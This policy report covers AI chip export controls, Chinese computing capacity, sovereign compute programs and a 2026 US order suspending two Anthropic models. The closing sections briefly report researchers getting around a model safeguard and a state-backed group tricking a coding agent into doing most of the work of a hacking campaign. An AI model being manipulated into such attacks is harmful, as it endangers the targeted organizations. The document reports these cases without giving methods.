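Renting became the largest of these three routes. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing that China rented in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s. It also includes a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, made in October, before the remote access rule.

Analysts compare chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak eight-bit speed by the H100's. The measure ignores memory, connections and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

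| Source of computing | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad in 2026 | No figure | About 1,000,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, sold by March 2026 | 907,000 | About 690,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | About 600,000 |
| H20s and similar chips, 2024–2025 | 1.9 million projected | About 285,000 if all were H20s |

On these estimates, China rented more computing abroad in 2026 than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold could provide. If BIS can enforce the remote access rule, it could therefore deprive China of more computing than a permanent end to H200 sales would.

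### Doing more with fewer chips

With fewer chips, Chinese developers had more reason to use each one efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives two examples. Developers process users' requests in large batches, so the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory once per batch instead of once per user. They also use separate groups of chips for reading requests and writing answers, because reading depends mostly on processing speed, while writing depends mostly on memory.

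*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, links the controls to the growing number of efficient open-weight models from China. The controls were probably one cause among several, since American developers also want to cut costs. American developers can also copy any method a Chinese company publishes, so efficiency helps China make better use of its chips but does not by itself narrow the gap with companies that have many more.

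### Epoch AI's study of Horinger

Huawei's datacenter campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images and public documents.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment, because AI servers use far more electricity than ordinary ones in the same space, and almost all of it turns into heat that the building has to remove. They identified the type, size and number of rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could handle. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in total. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three were running.

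The images could not show which chips were inside, so the authors inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use about four months after sale. They estimated that the three working buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to about 81,000 H100s. On its data page for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that the site had cost $6.4 billion and expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

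Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacenter in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Even at the upper end the gap is very large, but this compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese datacenters may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

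Production figures are a better guide to the national gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

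### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the code DeepSeek uses in its live service, where it had already handled heavy traffic.

*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives DeepSeek's operating figures. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Half of users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the answer to begin, and a single answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

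DeepSeek also reported that each chip could read 929,600 tokens of input a second, but most of that speed came from reusing earlier work. When a request repeats text that the system has already processed, as happens throughout a long conversation, the system can retrieve the stored result. It did this for 97.2 percent of the input. Each chip processed only 26,030 new tokens a second, and dividing that by the remaining 2.8 percent gives 929,600. The larger number is useful for estimating costs, but it reflects DeepSeek's software and its users' habits more than the speed of Huawei's chip.

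Software had been one of the main weaknesses of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described it as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's work has partly changed this. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026), who tested the Ascend 950 for SemiAnalysis, call Huawei's system mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They explain that Huawei had no leading AI lab to prove its chips, while DeepSeek could not buy the computing it needed. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported DeepSeek's view that Ascend chips can now provide AI services at the highest standard.

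DeepSeek's figures are for running a model, which is easier than training one. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware. Some Chinese companies do train on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's statement that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

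Epoch AI's estimates and DeepSeek's account are compatible, because DeepSeek has shown that an Ascend chip can serve customers well, but Huawei makes too few of them. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

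Horinger runs mostly on the 910C, the model in which investigators found TSMC processors. Later batches may contain processors from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, but part of China's largest known workaround probably depends on Taiwanese-made processors that Huawei obtained in breach of the rules.

### China's controls on minerals

China also had chokepoints. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China required export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of magnets.

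In October 2025 China announced a rule that closely resembled the American one on foreign-made goods. A product from any country could need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. China suspended the rule the following month under a trade truce.

The mineral controls produced results faster than Huawei's factories did. About three months after China introduced the rare-earth licenses, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Lutnick had an interest in presenting the chip sales as part of a good bargain, and Nvidia had lobbied for them, so the minerals may not have been the only reason for resuming them.

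Dependent states in the telegraph era rarely had anything comparable to withhold. France could delay a German cable to Brazil, but it could not deprive Britain of anything British industry needed. China's response was partly retaliation, which made withholding chips more damaging to the United States but did not replace American chips or create shared rules. The retaliation also gave other countries a reason to open mines and refineries outside China, so it may become less effective with repeated use.

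### Do the controls preserve a decisive lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that China's chip shortage will worsen as AI models need more computing. CSIS notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that a leading model might need millions by 2030. It thinks China can match today's largest training runs by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips, but won't be able to do so once a single model needs millions. On this view, even a temporary advantage could be decisive if very advanced AI arrives soon and gives the first country to build it a lasting lead.

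*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by CFR, another American research institute, makes a similar case against selling the H200. It calculates that three million of those chips in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because if Huawei now makes a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would take it to four times Nvidia's current output. But nobody expects such an increase, so the mistake barely weakens the wider argument.

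Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have won. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia chips freely would have had little reason to spend months rewriting software for Ascend. DeepSeek has done that work and published the results, so every other Ascend customer benefits. The software would still exist if the United States lifted the controls. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this argument, because it held back American chips even when Washington was willing to sell them and Chinese companies were short of computing power.

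So far, the gap in models has been much smaller than the gap in chips. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, puts the American lead at about nine months, up from an earlier three to six months. This rough estimate suggests that a 25-fold difference in chip production has left China less than a year behind. Parekh attributes China's success in keeping up to smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of answers from American models to train Chinese ones. The United States and its AI companies acted against all three in November 2026. If the controls work as supporters expect, the gap between the models should widen noticeably over the next year or two.

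Whether a nine-month lead is decisive depends mostly on how fast AI advances. It matters little if AI improves gradually for decades, since China would have time to build its own chip industry. But it could matter a lot if AI systems soon take over most AI research, because a country with more chips could run more of these systems and extend its lead. People who disagree about the controls often disagree more about how fast AI will advance than about Huawei.

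### What CoCom achieved

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran similar controls against the Soviet Union through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members, Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, uses CoCom's history to question the controls on China.

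Evidence from the Cold War partly supports those who want to preserve a lead. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He had reason to think well of a policy he had run, but the economist Philip Hanson also concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. A delay of two to five years would matter more in AI, where models become outdated within months, than it did in submarine design.

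Restricted technology also got past CoCom's controls. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter because Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union machines for milling better propellers. The CIA had earlier found that weak enforcement helped Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

In the Toshiba case, the Soviet navy needed only a few milling machines, each of which could make propellers for years. A country that wants to compete in AI, by contrast, needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to replace them regularly, so small-scale smuggling achieves little. Chipmaking machines and knowledge are more like the milling machines, because a factory can use them again and again. On this evidence, the controls on chipmaking equipment deserve more attention than the search for smuggled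 chips.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* points to another difference, which favours China. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology but was bad at spreading it through its economy and improving it, and this may explain more of the Western lead than CoCom does. China's companies compete with one another, sell to the world and improve on what they buy, so a delay that lasted decades for the Soviet Union could be much shorter for China.

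CoCom's lists also grew. Officials began with weapons and other finished products, then tried to control the knowledge needed to make them, and by the late 1970s the Pentagon had a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Allies resented the longer lists and American attempts to punish their companies. American controls on China have expanded similarly, from individual firms in 2018 and 2019 to chips, machines, memory and now rentals. Each addition closed a gap but also made the policy harder to enforce and gave more foreign companies a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

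### What China was planning before 2022

China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It created a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and in 2015 the Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 percent domestic supply for core components and materials. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on a list that restricted sales to it.

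In an early example, the American government refused in 2015 to license Intel processors for several Chinese supercomputers. In June 2016 a supercomputer with Chinese processors became the fastest in the world. Processors take years to design, so Chinese engineers must have started before the American refusal. Felten and Guilleaume had similarly planned a German Atlantic cable before British censorship gave Germany a reason to want one.

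China was also planning to pool its computing. Early in 2022 the government approved a national network of datacenter hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives its target for 2025 as 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, at 32-bit precision. CSIS contrasts this with about 8,840 exaflops at leading American AI labs, but it seems to count the American chips at a much lower precision, at which they are many times faster, so the true difference was smaller.

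These plans had limited success while Nvidia chips were easy to buy. Whatever the government preferred, Chinese AI companies mostly chose Nvidia because its chips were faster and had better software. Another Phoenix (凤凰网) article, *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), dates the change in attitude to May 2019, when the restrictions on Huawei made many technology companies realize that they too could suddenly lose a supplier.

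Even without the American controls, China would almost certainly have subsidized its own AI chips, but it would have had more difficulty persuading its best developers to use them. DeepSeek released its software for Huawei's Ascend chips about seven and a half years after the restrictions on Huawei and four years after the October 2022 controls. China now has a working alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it remains dependent on foreign computing because Huawei still cannot make enough chips to replace them.

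## Chip limits for allies and other countries

China can make some of its own AI chips, but almost every other country has to buy them from American companies. Few of these countries have anything like China's minerals to bargain with. In January 2025 the American government tried to limit how much computing power most of them could import. It dropped the limits four months later and has since made separate deals with individual governments.

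### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to all other countries together. The estimates come from customs records, which are useful because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. SunMedia's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

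The common estimate that the two countries have 90 percent between them comes from an older count of chip clusters, from June 2025, which probably misses many small installations in other countries. Europe's share is small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, find that all the major AI datacenters publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than a single cluster that Amazon and Anthropic have in Indiana.

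Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But an industry's owners can be based in a different country from its operations. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam were linked to one position, and activity on Vietnamese territory to four. They conclude that neither headquarters nor local activity is enough to give a government control.

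Abu Dhabi and the United States share control of the emirate's "sovereign AI cloud". *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, includes the project, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The emirate's government sponsors the cloud, Oracle runs it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. Abu Dhabi can inspect the building, apply its own law to the data or cut off the electricity. The American government can give orders to Oracle and decide whether Nvidia may deliver more chips. Of these two American powers, only an order to Oracle could stop the service at once.

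*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 datacenters outside the United States, says that a legal claim over a datacenter gives a government real control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates. International agreements can also limit that control. Britain could put a censor in any cable station on its soil, whoever owned the cable. A country that hosts an AI datacenter has less power than Britain had, because American export rules still apply to the chips abroad.

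Many countries have little computing capacity to control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of the chips that public cloud companies offer for rent. It distinguishes a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

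The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in its last days in office. It sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | Preferential |
| Middle | Most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia | Up to a national cap |
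| Restricted | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Almost none |

The cap used total processing performance (TPP), the same measure as the controls on China. A middle-group country's basic allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than 20 times that much computing power at a single site. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count against the cap.

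Datacenter companies could get exemptions, but had to track their advanced chips and closed models worldwide and report on them regularly. In Rhodium Group's view, the Commerce Department restricted exports everywhere and then granted exceptions so that it would have the leverage to make companies watch for chips leaking to China. Leaks were a problem. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

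The framework also put the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which about 30,000 H100s could perform in a little over three months if each ran at 40 percent of its peak speed for 16-bit calculations. Open-weight models were exempt. Foreigners could still use closed models over the internet, because the control covered copies of the weights and not the models' answers.

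A middle-group country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a model of that size in about two months. The cap would therefore have let such a country train a strong model by the standards of early 2025, but would have prevented it from keeping up as training runs grew.

### Objections and rescission

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favored countries. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group, although all 27 belonged to the same single market. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

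Israel was in the middle group too. *Silicon Borders*, a critique in the Egyptian policy journal *The Cairo Review*, points out that even such a close ally might have faced higher barriers, with some exceptions if an American company such as Microsoft ran the datacenter. The framework thus made it easier for countries in this group to host American-owned computing than to own computing themselves.

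The same article argues that the controls were unfair to developing countries, which would bear part of the burden of a policy aimed at China. International trade is supposed to benefit all participants fairly, and these countries were already at a disadvantage in the digital economy. In the controls' favor, the article says they might keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, and that an American lead of a few years could leave time to develop AI safely. The author doubts that the controls work well enough to justify the harm, and recommends limiting them to truly strategic technology. The United States had earlier had a similar dispute over supercomputers. In 1987, after years of argument between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, it licensed a mid-powered Cray supercomputer for India.

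American chip companies disliked the framework because it limited their sales and, they said, made the United States less competitive. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The Commerce Department said the framework would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

No country ever reached its cap, so the framework can't have had much direct effect on anyone's computing power, but it did change what other governments expected. Egan (2025) writes in *Global Compute and National Security* that it clearly signaled that the United States was "willing and able" to control access to computing, and that even close allies were calling for computing from non-American suppliers. Rescinding the framework could not fully reverse those expectations, because the laws that had allowed it were still in force.

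### Deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration negotiated country by country rather than replacing the framework with a general rule. During a presidential tour of the Gulf in May 2025, it announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Egan reports that the UAE agreement included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi partnership included agreements between companies for more than $80 billion in cross-border AI investments.

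The UAE had been in the middle group, so its new annual quota was ten times the number of H100s it had been allowed over three years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so the campus's five gigawatts could supply roughly three to four million. Even if every imported chip went there, filling the campus would take about six to eight years.

In return, both countries agreed to invest in the United States. The UAE also accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) compares such deals to the arms diplomacy of the mid-twentieth century, because they tied chips to security guarantees, investment and political alignment. Ereli argues that a country that accepts these terms gets computing power now but becomes more dependent, since future deliveries will require staying aligned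 with US policy at the time.

Bilateral deals suit buyers with a lot to offer. The Gulf states had capital and cheap energy, and got far more chips than the framework would have allowed them. A poorer country has less to trade and no guaranteed amount under bilateral bargaining, while the framework would at least have given it a published allowance.

### The export program and the withdrawn draft rule

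The administration also set up the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries American technology for building their own "sovereign AI". According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the buyer decides how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use. But the chips, leading models and cloud services still come from the United States or remain under American control, even when the datacenter is in the buyer's country.

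In an April article on the program, CNAS (2026) reports that foreign governments fear American access to their data and "kill switches" in American products. It recommends confidential computing, which hides data even from the cloud company while a model is processing it. This is a sensible answer to the first fear because it makes interception much harder. It doesn't address the second, because a company that cannot read a customer's data can still close the customer's account.

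In March 2026 a draft regulation from the Commerce Department leaked. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The terms depended on the size of the order, and Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes three levels, all measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

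- For up to 1,000 chips, a simplified review and possible exemptions.
- For larger installations, approval in advance. The buyer might have to disclose its business activities and let American officials inspect the site.
- For 200,000 chips belonging to one company in one country, talks between the two governments and investment in American AI infrastructure.

The draft AI chip regulations had no favored group of countries, so as written, allies would have needed permission like any other country. The Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis noted that the draft did not cover model weights. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach behind its Middle East agreements. *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (Axios, 2026) reported that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries, and quoted an industry source who called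 the draft "diffusion 2.0".

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the first reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary. The remote access rule of November 2026 again restricted chip sales to datacenters in other countries, but mainly to those that serve Chinese companies. At the start of December, the United States still had no general rule on how many chips a friendly country could buy. The lack of a rule gives American negotiators more freedom but makes planning harder for a government that wants to build a datacenter over five or ten years.

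### Sovereign compute programs

Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state can keep using without another state's consent. Many governments now fund what they call sovereign compute. CNAS's index listed one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, in 67 countries. About three-fifths are infrastructure, such as datacenters and supercomputers, and most of the rest are models. Infrastructure projects began to increase sharply in mid-2024, before the Diffusion Framework, so the framework cannot have started the trend. The framework may have added to the trend, since the busiest six months on record were the second half of 2025.

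The money is much more concentrated than the projects are. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent. These totals should be read with caution because they combine announced plans with money governments have already spent.

The examples in the table vary widely in size. The EU figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski, India's budget from Ereli, and the others from CNAS.

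| Program | Budget | Chips | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories" | Part of a €200 billion target | Four or five sites with about 100,000 each | Imported |
| Abu Dhabi sovereign AI cloud | $3.54 billion | More than 4,000 | Nvidia |
| India's national compute program | $1.25 billion | No figure | Mostly foreign |
| Adastra2, France | €25 million | 112 | AMD |
| African Compute Initiative, South Africa | About $4.2 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
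| A.X K1 model, South Korea | Not disclosed | Up to 1,536 | Nvidia |

Budgets are a poor measure of computing power. Abu Dhabi's works out to almost $900,000 per chip, so it must cover much more than chips. The EU's plan is the largest in the table, but all its gigafactories together would have 400,000 to 500,000 processors, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in Colossus 2. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, which raises the cost of every training run. At the other extreme, the South African project at the University of Cape Town expects about 100 users in its first year and 300 by the third, from at least five institutions.

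South Korea's A.X K1 shows what a mid-sized program can do. A consortium under SK Telecom trained the open-weight model from scratch in about 73 days on 1,536 chips. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is one-fiftieth of the Diffusion Framework's threshold for controlled models, and the chips amount to about 3 percent of a middle-group country's allowance. South Korea was in the favored group, so this cap didn't apply to it. Most national programs would have run out of money long before reaching the cap. It would mainly have affected countries that wanted to host very large datacenters, such as the UAE.

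### Reduced dependence or a different supplier

Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a declared American partner. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own datacenter to avoid relying on American cloud companies ends up relying on another layer of American technology instead.

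The share of projects with no declared foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026. This measure leaves out ordinary purchases from foreign suppliers, so the rise may not reflect growing independence. A.X K1's listed partners are all Korean, although the consortium trained it on Nvidia chips. A Spanish supercomputing project with a $97 million budget lists only Spanish and EU partners and names no chip supplier.

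In one way, a government that builds its own datacenter buys in a less competitive market than one that rents, since cloud computing is much less concentrated than chip packaging on Akimitsu's index. A government that rents can switch cloud companies, while one that builds has to deal directly with a small number of chip suppliers. But the cloud companies need the same chips, so a government that rents also depends on those suppliers indirectly.

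CNAS's conclusion correctly identifies the suppliers but doesn't consider how long a country could manage without them. Unlike a customer who rents, a government that owns its chips and has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using both during an embargo, although it will need spare parts and will gradually fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run such models for government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training models that match the leading ones costs billions, and the cost rises every year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small countries run existing open-weight models instead, and advise them to keep copies of the weights because a government might later restrict the websites that distribute them.

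Most governments that build models already start from someone else's model. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose their base, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that Alibaba's Qwen is used in five countries, including the UAE, even though the UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China. About 40 percent of model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign providers. All these models are well behind the leading ones, but some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's models did.

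CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the frontier may reasonably care more about adopting AI quickly than about owning it. A government that waits for a domestic chip could lose years of AI use, even though its foreign supplier might never have cut it off. This argument is strongest where access to foreign chips is predictable. CNAS advises the US government to make access more predictable, because uncertainty helps drive other countries to build domestic alternatives.

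Very few of these programs try to replace the chips themselves, whereas Germany had its own cable factory by the time it laid its second Atlantic cable. South Korea is closer than most countries to replacing imported chips, because the A.X K1 consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips. Other countries usually plan to build domestic data centers with imported chips, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

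## The June 2026 order that cut off two AI models

Most people use the leading AI models through the developers' servers. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered one developer, Anthropic, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models without a license. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the one for general use stayed off for almost three weeks.

### From release to reinstatement

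Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

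The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a license to give either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

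Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That day, Anthropic was still talking to the government about when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

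### From exporting a chip to using a model

Companies can export chips and copies of a model's weights, but someone who uses a model over the internet only sends it text and receives an answer. The Diffusion Framework of 2025 had not restricted this kind of use.

In the June letter, the department went further and treated remote access to a running model as a "release" of controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American law already treats giving controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Under this rule, a French engineer in California needed a license to use a controlled model, just as one in Paris did.

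The department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can inform a company of this requirement privately by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that chip exporters often receive such letters about particular customers, but that none had been as broad as this one.

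There were three reasons to doubt that these powers covered the use of a model. BIS had long advised that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, make or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

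In a letter published on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and the public as the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that this type of letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Although the department had withdrawn the controls, it still claimed the power to impose them, and Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model.

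The remote access rule of November 2026 seems to have a firmer legal basis, because it attaches conditions to the sale of chips, which do cross borders.

### Why American customers lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can indicate roughly where someone is, and a payment card usually shows the country where it was issued, but neither proves citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' products, so the developer may know which company is the customer but not who typed the question.

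British censors in the Boer War could apply different rules to telegrams for Lourenço Marques and Cape Colony because every telegram carried a destination. The American order was harder to apply because it depended on a fact about the user that an AI request does not contain.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did give American customers a reason to object to the order. But the second letter supports Anthropic's practical explanation. In it, the department exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organizations, rather than making those organizations separate their staff by nationality.

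### The security case and its weaknesses

The department feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models to attack computer systems. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Shortly before the order, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about it, but told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

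One argument for the order is that a government cannot undo an attack by a hostile intelligence service, so it may be sensible to stop access first and investigate afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a precedent, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. The group gained access even though Anthropic did not sell its models in China.

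Anthropic also made concessions in response to the order. It trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. It agreed in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

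Anthropic mainly objected that the method revealed no dangerous capability that other models lacked. In its tests, several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The department never publicly explained why it had restricted only Anthropic's models.

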